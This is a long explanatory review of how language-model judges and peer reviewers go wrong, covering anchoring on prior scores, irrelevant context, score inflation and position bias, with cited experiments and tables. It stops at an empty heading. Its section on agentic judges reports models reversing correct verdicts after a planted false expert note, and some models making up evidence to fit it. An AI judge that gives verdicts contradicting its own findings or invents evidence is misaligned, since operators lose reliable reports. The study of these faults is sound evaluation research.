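# Anchoring, irrelevant context and inflated ratings in language-model judges and reviewers

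## How language models are used as judges, and three ways their scores go wrong

A language-model judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, used to score, rank or accept work such as another model's answer, a student's exam script or a scientific paper. People turned to these judges because human ratings are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave an early reason to trust them. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

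Researchers have since documented several faults in judges' scores, three of which recur across very different uses. Scores drift towards a number or verdict the judge has already seen (anchoring), change when someone adds material irrelevant to the criterion (distraction), and are often too high, particularly for weak work (inflation). The strength of each fault depends on the model, the year and the kind of work.

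### What a judge receives and returns

A judge usually gets four things in one block of text, the prompt: the task, the work, a rubric that sets out the criteria, and a scale. A short invented example:

> Task: summarise the attached article in three sentences.
> Summary to grade: (text of the summary)
> Rubric: grade factual accuracy only. 5 = no errors, 3 = one minor error, 0 = the main claim is wrong.
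> Return a score from 0 to 5 and a one-sentence reason.

The output might be: score 3, reason "The summary dates the merger to 2019, but the article has 2018."

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), language-model judges scored summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers from 0 to 5. A score of 4.0 counted as a pass. The judges returned the score, an accept-or-reject verdict, a rationale and a set of flags in a fixed format that software can read, so a program can act on the score without anyone reading the rationale.

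### The formats and where people use them

In single-answer scoring, the judge gives one piece of work a score on a fixed scale. In pairwise comparison, it sees two pieces of work and picks the better one or declares a tie. In either format, the judge can also be given a reference answer, which is a good solution to check the work against.

Zheng and colleagues describe the trade-offs. Comparing every pair among n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so 20 answers need 190 and 200 need 19,900. Single-answer scoring needs only one call per answer, but it can miss small differences, and its scores may shift if the judge model changes. A reference answer helps most where the judge might not know the right answer or might be misled about it. On ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when it reasoned step by step first, and in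 3 when it had a reference. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong solutions in the prompt had misled it.

Comparing answers seems easier than scoring them. *SoK: Grading Open-Text Legal Answers* (2026), a review of research on marking law exams and similar work, describes a study in which attorneys' pairwise judgments recovered the order of the quality levels almost perfectly, while rubric scores barely did. A grader built on GPT-5.4 also followed the attorneys' ordering better when it compared answers than when it applied the rubric. But a comparison doesn't show whether the better of two essays deserves a pass, and the concept of inflation doesn't apply to it.

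This largely explains why the two formats have different uses. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that mark mathematics solutions, describes pairwise comparison as central to collecting preferences for training models, and single-answer scoring as suited to cases where someone needs an absolute level, such as grading and feedback to students. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models, use both. MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions built by Zheng and colleagues, works with either format. HealthBench and ResearchQA attach a separate rubric to each question, as *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes.

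In training, a judge stands in for human raters. It labels the better of two answers, or scores each, and the developer trains another model to produce answers like those the judge rated higher. The other model can then learn any irrelevant feature that raises the judge's scores. Companies also use judges in products to filter content or decide whether a draft needs another revision. Exam marking is more tightly defined. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the judge awards points against defined criteria and levels, on questions that carry official point values.

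Language models are also used in peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication. An LLM reviewer is a judge that reads a paper and writes a review with a rating. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, cite the AAAI-26 conference as the largest deployment to date. The conference added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. In King and Worthington's own experiments, AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But a review can identify a paper's weaknesses well and still give too high a rating, so the quality of the review and the accuracy of the rating need separate tests.

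### Conference reviewing and the ICLR scale

Much of the evidence on LLM reviewers comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that makes its reviews and ratings public. In its *2026 Reviewer Guide*, ICLR asks each reviewer to read the paper, judge whether it supports its claims and whether those claims matter, and write a review with an initial recommendation. The authors then reply, reviewers may change their ratings, and the area chair overseeing the paper's discussion weighs the result. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers and 5,355 accepted papers, 27.4% of valid submissions.

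Some of those reviews came from models. A fully generated review is written by a model and left unchanged, while an LLM-assisted review is submitted by a human but shows signs of model use in its text. In 2026, ICLR allowed reviewers to use models for help with writing if they disclosed it. For the 2027 conference, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also requires reviewers who use a model to submit their own original assessment.

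From 2023 to 2025, ICLR's overall rating had six levels. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) lists them as 1 (strong reject), 3 (reject), 5 (just below the acceptance threshold), 6 (just above it), 8 (accept, good paper) and 10 (strong accept). There was no neutral option, and the levels were two points apart except for 5 and 6, which were one point apart. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that by 2025 about six in ten ratings were a 5 or a 6. ICLR changed the scale to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 for 2026 and to 1 to 4 for 2027, so raw ratings from different years are not always comparable.

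### Anchoring and distraction

Write R(y | p) for the score that a judge gives to work y under criterion p. Now add to the work or the prompt some material a that has no bearing on p. A sound judge's score stays where it was:

R(y, a | p) = R(y | p)

This property is called invariance, and both anchoring and distraction break it. In anchoring, a is a value or judgment that the judge sees before giving its own, such as a prior score (a still-visible score from an earlier evaluation), and R moves towards it. In distraction, a is a distractor, such as flattery, or a more confident tone when the criterion is whether an answer follows formatting instructions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) defines "distracted evaluation" in nearly this form. In pairwise comparison, R is a choice instead of a number, and the judge fails if a changes that choice.

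The idea of anchoring goes back to Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether a quantity, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, was higher or lower than that number, and asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. High-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. Their median estimate was 512 when the sequence began with 1 and 2,250 when it began with 8.

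A prior score, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, can be relevant. If a competent judge gave an essay 2 out of 5, that is evidence about the essay, and Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate when individual ratings are noisy. They therefore drew their prior scores at random, so that the scores carried no information about the text, and tested whether mean scores were the same with and without them. A real prior score may deserve some weight, but an operator who wants a second opinion doesn't get one if the judge relies on the earlier score.

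Invariance tests have a large practical advantage because they don't require knowing the correct score. Testers give the judge the same work with and without an addition that shouldn't affect the score, and a systematic difference is a fault whatever score the work deserves. But these tests miss many other faults, and even a judge that gave every text a 3 would pass.

A judge can give the same prompt different scores on different runs, so researchers usually compare average scores and report a 95% confidence interval and Cohen's d. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. If the interval for a shift in scores excludes zero, chance alone is unlikely to explain the shift. Cohen's d is the difference between two mean scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. A half-point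 drop with a standard deviation of one point gives d = −0.5. Because of this division, a small shift in tightly bunched scores can produce a larger d than a big shift in scattered ones, so it is useful to look at the shift in points as well.

### Inflation and compression

Inflation and compression concern the level of the scores, and measuring them takes something to compare with. Let H(y) be a yardstick, usually the human score of the same work. Inflation is a positive mean gap:

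mean of [R(y | p) − H(y)] > 0

Compression means that the judge uses a narrow part of the scale, so weak and strong work get similar scores. If we fit a straight line R = c + bQ, where R is the judge's score and Q is the quality of the work on the same scale, compression means that the slope b is less than 1.

Four invented papers, rated on the ICLR scale, show that the two faults are separate. We treat their quality as known, and papers C and D deserve acceptance.

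| | Quality | Shifted judge | Flat judge | Floored judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Paper B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Paper C | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Paper D | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 7.25 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Mean gap | | +1.75 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Slope | | 1.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| AUC | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen good paper outscores a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting one half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

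The shifted judge scores every paper one point too high but ranks all four correctly. A conference that accepts its top half would still choose the right papers, but one that accepts everything rated 6 or more would wrongly accept paper B. The flat judge matches the average exactly, so it would look unbiased in a study that reported only the mean gap, but it is useless because its scores do not separate good papers from bad ones. The floored judge never scores below 6. It inflates scores by one point on average, but the gap is three points on paper A, one on paper B and zero on the two good papers, so the average understates how much it inflates the scores of weak papers. When testers know which work is faulty, they can measure errors directly with the true positive rate (the share of good work that the judge accepts) and the true negative rate (the share of bad work that it rejects).

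Even a one-level change in a rating can affect whether a paper is accepted. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models ICLR 2026 as accepting the papers with the highest mean ratings. In that model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer's rating moved by one level.

### Human ratings as a yardstick

The true quality of a real paper is unknown, and the human ratings used instead are noisy. *DeepInstructor* (2026) found that among 112,001 pairs of ICLR reviewers who rated the same paper on an even-numbered scale, 33.9% gave the same score and 19.75% differed by four points or more. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, another large machine-learning conference, in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. The committees disagreed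 on whether to accept 23% of them, while random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Random error in human reviews limits how well any judge can agree with them. Arbuzov and colleagues treat each review as the paper's quality plus a random error whose variance is v times that of quality. Two reviews of the same paper then correlate at 1/(1 + v), and a single review correlates with quality at 1/√(1 + v). For ICLR 2027 they estimate v at 4.21, so two reviews would correlate at 0.19, and even a judge that measured quality without error would correlate at only 0.44 with a single review. "Quality" here means whatever judgment reviewers share, which can also be wrong.

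Conversely, agreement can look better than it is. *SoK* describes a Thai bar-exam study in which three examiners disagreed about a point the grading rules did not cover. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible.

Random error largely averages out over many papers, so noise alone is a poor explanation for a steady gap between a judge's mean rating and that of human reviewers. Noise does flatten the slope of the judge's scores against human ratings, through regression to the mean. The gap also doesn't show whose ratings are at the right level, and human ratings shift over time. ICLR's mean first-round rating fell from 4.94 in 2023 to 4.78 in 2025 on an unchanged scale, and Arbuzov and colleagues cannot tell whether reviewers grew stricter or a smaller share of papers stood out. If reviewers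 grew stricter, an unchanged judge would look 0.16 points more inflated in 2025 than in 2023. Among the 2025 papers that reached a decision, reviewers raised 30% of first-round ratings after discussion and lowered 1.5%, so the same judge will also look more inflated against first-round ratings than against final ones.

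## Experiments that show the judge an earlier score

Early tests of anchoring in language models asked them to estimate quantities. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered questions after seeing a high or a low number as a hint. In 151 of 162 comparisons, the answers were higher after the higher hint. A judge has more information than a model guessing a quantity, because its prompt contains the work and a rubric. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether an earlier score still changes the judge's score.

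### Eight judges and a random prior score

The experiment used 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2, which did not serve as a judge, wrote one answer per task, with instructions to be competent but not exceptional. The researchers checked the answers by hand and replaced any that were uniformly excellent or poor. Each judge then scored the same 20 answers under three conditions:

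- No metadata: the task, the answer and the rubric.
- Revision note: the same, plus a statement that the answer is a revision.
- Prior score: the revision note, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a prior score drawn at random between 0 and 3.99.

Every prior score was below the pass mark of 4.0 because the design imitates a loop in which a program sends only rejected work back for revision and another judgment. The researchers ran eight models at four temperatures (settings for how much randomness goes into the output), with 100 calls for each combination. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the prior-score condition with the condition that had no metadata.

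| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% confidence interval | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
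| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Scores fell clearly for five judges and barely for two, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect. The two small rises in acceptance could be due to chance. Among the three Llama models, scores moved the most for the smallest and the least for the middle one, so model size does not explain the pattern. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest drop in points but also by far the widest interval, so how far its scores fell depended heavily on the text.

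How far acceptance falls depends on the size of the score shift and on how many scores are just above the pass mark. Gemma-2-9B lost more acceptances than DeepSeek-R1, although its mean score fell only about a quarter as far. An operator who checked only average scores would have missed most of the effect on Gemma.

The intervals come from resampling the 20 tasks, not the individual calls. A hundred calls on one text give a precise estimate of a judge's mean score for that text, but almost no information about how it would score another. The sample size for generalizing to new texts is therefore closer to 20 than to 185,271.

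Averaged over the eight judges, the drop was 0.34 points for factual answers, 0.32 for summaries, 0.28 for creative writing and only 0.05 for code reviews. Perhaps an earlier opinion influences judgments about a bug in a program less than judgments about the quality of a story. But each category contains only five texts, and the judges differed most from one another on code reviews, so the weak effect there may come from the particular texts.

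Scores also fell where they had room to rise. The researchers looked at the 60 combinations of model and task whose mean score without metadata was between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points. The ceiling at 5 therefore doesn't account for the effect, though it may add to it, because any disturbance to the prompt would tend to lower scores that are already near the maximum.

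### Whether the size of the prior score matters

Anchoring in the classic sense is a matter of degree. If s is the score that a judge would give on its own, a is the anchor and w is the weight of the anchor, the anchored score is

s′ = (1 − w)s + wa

On this account, a prior score of 1.0 should lower a judge's new score much more than a prior score of 3.9. The alternative is a threshold response, in which any failing prior score lowers the new score by about the same amount.

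Kapetanovic and colleagues looked for the difference in the probabilities behind GPT-4.1's scores. A language model writes its output in small units called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. GPT-4.1 makes these probabilities available to users. The probe worked as follows:

1. The researchers picked one creative-writing text on which GPT-4.1 had reacted strongly, and set the temperature to zero.
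2. They made 100 calls without metadata, 100 with the revision note, and 100 at each of four prior scores: 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9.
3. At the point in the output where the score begins, they read off the probabilities of the digits "3", "4" and "5".
4. They compared these probabilities with and without a prior score, and then across the four prior scores.

Without metadata, the probability that the score's first digit was "5" was 0.926, and the probability that it was "4" was 0.074. With a prior score in the prompt, the probability of "4" rose to 1.000 after rounding and that of "5" fell to zero. Raising the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 changed these probabilities by less than 0.001, which is what a threshold response to the presence of a score would look like.

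The mean score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision note alone and 4.36 with a prior score, so the note accounts for almost a third of the drop. With a prior score, the first digit was almost always 4, so a mean of 4.36 implies that GPT-4.1 was giving scores with decimals. The probe looks only at the first digit, so it would not detect a drop from 4.6 to 4.2 and could miss a graded response between 4 and 5.

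On another text, from a summarization task about relativity, GPT-4.1's mean score was 4.245 without metadata and 3.817 across the same four prior scores. Within those four, its score rose gradually, by 0.267 for each extra point of prior score. With w = 0.267, s = 4.245 and the average prior score of 2.475, the formula above gives 3.77, close to the observed mean. For this text, a weighted average that gives the prior score about a quarter of the weight describes the judge well without a threshold.

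The Llama models add little support. In Llama-3.2-3B, the probability of "4" fell from 0.995 to 0.977 and the mean score fell by 0.12. The 8B and 70B models showed practically no change from the no-metadata condition. Their probabilities were also flat across the four prior scores, but that is not evidence for or against a threshold if the judge did not react at all.

Testing only prior scores on one side of the pass mark can also hide a threshold. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited a system for flagging suspicious Bitcoin transactions, in which a detector gives each transaction a risk score between 0 and 1 and a judge sees that score alongside other evidence. They kept the evidence fixed and changed the score. Llama 3.1 8B flagged nothing at 0.1 or 0.3, 15% of samples at 0.5, and everything at 0.7 and 0.9. Testing only the two lowest scores would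 have suggested that the size of the score was irrelevant. The prompt told the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier based on the score, so the instructions account for part of the jump. With the same prompt, Qwen2.5 14B's flagging rate rose more gradually, from 0% at the two lowest scores to 16% at 0.5, 45% at 0.7 and 62% at 0.9.

### Where in the network anchoring arises

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to look for the source of the effect inside a model. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), and each layer updates a set of internal values for every token. Activation patching takes three runs. The first is a normal run in which the researchers record the internal values. The second uses a corrupted input. The third repeats the corrupted run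 but restores the recorded values for one token at one layer. If this brings back the original answer, that token carried information that mattered for the answer at that layer.

Restoring the values for the anchor and the words around it made a difference only before the middle layers. Huang and colleagues therefore call the effect shallow and suggest that later reasoning can dilute it. The evidence for this is weak, because they patched only one model on ten questions, and the anchor tokens did not clearly matter more than ordinary words such as the subject of the question.

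Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced which connections between components carried the anchor's influence in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. These connections were concentrated in the earlier layers of the two Llama models, but lay in the middle and later layers of the two Qwen models. Within each model, low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their most important connections.

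Both studies used numerical estimates, and a model's susceptibility to anchoring on these appears to be a poor guide to how it will judge with a rubric. Huang and colleagues found an anchoring effect in 35% of their questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the Llama-3.1-8B judge's scores hardly changed in the rubric experiment. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, showed the opposite pattern. It was among the least anchored models on estimates, with an effect in 25% of questions compared with 60% for the smallest model, but as a judge it had the third-largest drop in points.

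### Wrong labels in a compliance system

The same fault affects judges that choose a category instead of giving a number. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns. Humans had labelled each item compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, built on Llama-3-8B, had labelled 219 of the items correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then judged the same items.

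GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the classifier's 222 errors when it saw no earlier label and 23.0% when it saw only the revision note. When it saw the classifier's wrong label, the rate fell to 11.3%. It repeated the classifier's mistake in 65.8% of cases without the label and in 81.5% with it. The revision note alone did not reduce accuracy, so the drop must come from what the last condition added, which was the label, the attempt number and a different layout.

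For the 219 correct classifications, the researchers replaced the right label with a randomly chosen wrong one. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with the wrong one. Of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without a label, it switched to the wrong label shown in 17, or 10.2% (95% interval 5.9% to 15.1%).

The label shown was always wrong in both groups, so the experiment measures the harm from a wrong label but not the benefit of a correct one. The classifier was no worse than the judge. Without seeing any label, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human label on 215 of the 441 items (48.8%), compared with 49.7% for the classifier, so it had some reason to give weight to the classifier's labels.

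### High scores and matched controls

The main experiment used only low prior scores, so it shows a downward pull but not whether an earlier high score inflates a later one. A score below the pass mark also implies that someone rejected the work, so the judge may have reacted to the rejection rather than the number. No condition put an irrelevant number in the same template, so the design can't separate the effect of the prior score from the effects of the attempt number and the changed layout. The experiment also used one text per task, all from the same model and of middling to good quality, so it doesn't show how judges treat plainly bad or excellent work.

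In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) asked three models to review 98 health-research papers and score them from 1 to 4. The prompt included a guide score, which it attributed to another model, and every paper was tested with all four possible guide scores. The final score matched the guide in 31.9% of cases, and the correlation between the two was 0.32. A reviewer that ignored the guide would match it in exactly 25% of cases, because its score for each paper would stay the same and equal one of the four guides. The guide therefore had a modest effect, even though the prompt told the models to treat it as a prior estimate and depart from it only on substantial evidence.

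The guide score moved ratings up as well as down. When it equalled the human score, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 31 of the 68 ratings that had been too low and 38 of the 82 that had been too high, or 46% of each. This is the best evidence here that an earlier high score can raise a rating, though most of the papers were good and few deserved a 1.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman used the kind of control that the rubric experiment lacked, though they tested estimates. Before each question, they put a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on some number, and compared it with the same sentence with the number replaced by an equally long string of X's. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's estimates moved down by 14% of the range of options after a low number and up by 20% after a high one. Since even an openly irrelevant number shifted the estimates, some of the drop in the rubric experiment might have occurred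 with any low number in the prompt. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) also found stronger effects for high anchors than for low ones, and more anchoring in less confident models, whether or not those models were accurate.

Marks on other people's work can act as anchors too. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models mark 275 physics essays. Showing the models sample essays with marks brought their average close to the human average and narrowed their marks to a smaller range than the human marks. Their ranking of the essays was still almost unrelated to the human ranking. The samples showed the models where marks usually fall, which made the scores look better calibrated but didn't help the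 models tell good essays from weak ones.

### Judges that can check the work

All the judges so far worked only from the text in the prompt. It seems reasonable to expect more resistance to anchoring from a judge that can run code and query a database to check the work. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this with four newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The judges had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as fixing a software bug or moving a database, and a separate automatic check determined the correct verdict.

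Each judge first assessed every item three times, and the majority became its verdict. The researchers then added a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, and ran the judge three more times. On all five datasets, the false note made every judge reverse some of its correct verdicts, up to 40% in the worst case. Sonnet 4.6 reversed 18% of its correct verdicts across the five datasets.

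In one example, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the work in deference to the expert. This was the usual pattern for the Claude models. In 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus 4.7's, the judge investigated much as before and reached the right conclusion, but gave the opposite verdict. A panel of three language models classified the reversals, so these percentages also depend on model judgments. The two open-weight models more often cut the investigation short or made up evidence to fit the note.

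Brown and colleagues also varied the note. A firm claim moved Sonnet 4.6 more than a hedged one, and a claim from a domain expert moved it more than one from an earlier language-model judge. A note that named a source but stated no verdict had about the same effect as filler text of the same length, which shows that the verdict mattered, not just the extra text. On four of the five datasets, notes alleging failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes alleging success. The exception was a set of software bugs with executable tests, where notes alleging success overturned more and led the judge to pass bad work. Together with the stronger effect of high anchors on estimates, this suggests that there is no general rule about which direction has the larger effect.

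### A prior score as evidence

The main objection to calling all this a fault is that a real prior score is evidence, which a rational judge should use. Suppose that two judges are equally accurate and make independent errors. If the first gives a text 2.0 and the second would give it 4.0, the best estimate from the two scores is 3.0. To be as accurate as possible, a second judge that knows the first score should therefore move halfway towards it. Under these assumptions, GPT-4.1 gave the prior score too little weight in the relativity task, at about a quarter. The prior scores in that experiment were random, but the judges were not told this.

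Some results support this objection. In Preiss and Yang's study, a correct guide score raised the share of Llama-3.1-405B's ratings that matched the human rating from 64% to 84%. No operator has a guide that is always correct, but the result shows that reviewers can benefit from good information. Chaughule and colleagues similarly argue that deferring to the detector was not irrational with their Bitcoin data, because the detector was fairly accurate, with an AUC of 0.87, and the transaction features were anonymous numbers that a language model could not interpret.

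In a revision loop, a low score for an earlier draft is weak evidence about a new version that may have fixed the draft's faults, and the point of scoring again is to find out whether it has. A judge also has no reason to defer to an earlier judgment when it has better evidence of its own, for example when it has counted all 200 rows and someone says the task is incomplete. The Bitcoin study also included cases with readable facts and a risk score that contradicted them. Llama 3.1 8B followed the wrong score in 96% of calls, compared with 42% for Qwen2.5 14B and 16% for Llama 3.1 70B.

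Even a judge that weighs the earlier score sensibly causes trouble if the operator then combines the two scores, because the first one counts twice. Take the scores of 2.0 and 4.0 again. Their average is 3.0. If the second judge sees the 2.0 and moves 30% of the way towards it, it reports 3.4, and the average drops to 2.7. In general, when the second judge gives the first score a weight of w, the average becomes

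((1 + w)/2) × first score + ((1 − w)/2) × second judge's own score

With w = 0.3, the first judge gets 65% of the weight and the second gets 35%, although the operator believes they count equally.

If the two judges' errors are independent and have equal variance, double counting at w = 0.3 reduces accuracy only slightly, raising the variance of the average by 9%. The false appearance of agreement is the bigger problem. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.4, so an operator who sends a text to a human whenever two judges differ by 1.5 points or more would not send this one. The same thing happened with labels in the compliance data, where the second judge endorsed the classifier's mistakes more often after seeing them.

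None of this applies if the operator discards the first score and acts only on the second. The evidence then counts once, and the effect on accuracy depends on how often the judge changes its verdict when it is wrong and when it is right. Sonnet 4.6 was somewhat more likely to change when it was wrong. The expert's note corrected 30% of its wrong verdicts but also overturned 18% of its correct ones. At those rates, showing the judge an opposing note improves accuracy only if the judge would otherwise be wrong in more than 37.5% of such disagreements. That might be true of a weak judge with a strong colleague, but not of a judge that is usually right.

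An operator who wants to combine two opinions can leave the first score out of the second judge's prompt and weight the two afterwards. Keeping the score in the prompt but telling the judge to ignore it or to reason step by step has had mixed results. Leaving the score out may not be enough either if it has already shaped the material the judge reads. In the Bitcoin system, another AI agent could see the risk score while it gathered the evidence. Even with the score hidden, features such as the number of wallets the agent had looked up separated high-scoring from low-scoring transactions with an AUC of 0.80.

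## Experiments that change the order of what the judge reads

A judge can anchor even when the prompt contains no outside score. It reads one answer before the other and one end of the scale before the other. When it scores several criteria in one response, it reads its own early scores before writing the later ones. Researchers test for these effects by rearranging the prompt without changing its content.

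### The order of two answers

Position bias is a preference for whichever answer stands in a particular place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues measured it by swapping the two answers, and most of their judges favoured the one shown first. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, made the same swap with 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, in more than 150,000 evaluations. The 22 tasks came from MT-Bench and from DevBench, a benchmark of software-development work. They used three measures:

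- Repetition stability: the judge gets the same prompt several times, and the measure is the share of verdicts that match its most common one, averaged over prompts.
- Position consistency: the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders.
- Preference fairness: the direction of the inconsistent verdicts, from −1 (always the answer shown first) through 0 (no lean) to +1 (always the answer shown second).

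Suppose a judge compares ten pairs in both orders. The same answer wins both times in seven pairs. In two pairs the judge picks whichever answer comes second, and in one pair whichever comes first. Position consistency is 7/10 = 0.7. For preference fairness, Shi and colleagues multiply each count of inconsistent pairs by its share of all inconsistent pairs and subtract, which gives 2 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 1. Scaled to the range that is possible with ten pairs, this is 0.1. When the judge can't declare a tie, the formula always reduces to

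preference fairness = r − p

where r is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the second-shown answer both times, and p is the same share for the first-shown answer. Here that is 0.2 − 0.1. Now suppose the judge also gets one prompt from each pair three times, and is unanimous on nine and splits two to one on the tenth. Repetition stability is (9 + 2/3)/10 = 0.97. A judge this steady would rarely reverse three verdicts in ten by chance, so the order probably caused most of the reversals.

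The table shows six of the 15 judges.

| Judge | Repetition stability, MT-Bench | Position consistency, MT-Bench | Preference fairness, MT-Bench | Position consistency, DevBench | Preference fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.23 | +0.75 |
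| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.62 | +0.23 | 0.84 | +0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict when it got the same MT-Bench prompt again, but it reversed its verdict on 24% of pairs when the answers were swapped. Claude 3 Haiku gave consistent verdicts across the two orders on only 23% of DevBench pairs, and nearly all its other verdicts favoured the second answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured neither position on one benchmark but clearly favoured one on the other. Judges could declare ties on DevBench but not on MT-Bench, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Prompt length made little difference.

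Judges were less consistent when choosing among three answers than between two. Four of them picked the best of three answers in three orderings, which put each answer in each position once. Consistency was 0.68 for GPT-4o, 0.67 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.55 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.34 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some of the drop is expected because three verdicts have to match instead of two. Picking at random would give 0.5 on pairs and 0.11 on lists of three.

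Newer judges favor one position less on average, but not uniformly. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far the first-shown answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.045 for GPT-4o, 0.083 for GPT-5.4, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Leaving ties aside, this gap is half the size of preference fairness, so Qwen's figure corresponds to about 0.38. Both measures miss reversals that cancel out, so a judge with a value near zero may still reverse many verdicts in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B also scored above 0.95 on test-retest reliability, so an operator who only repeated the same prompt would have thought them dependable.

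A judge with little position bias on one task can have much more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. On pairs of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs in which Haiku's verdict depended on the order. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) had judges pick the correct one of two mathematical proofs written in a computer-checkable language, and most models favoured the proof shown first. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% of the time in one order and 69.7% in the other. Anchoring on the first answer doesn't easily explain a preference for the second, so position bias probably has more than one cause.

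### What a reversal shows

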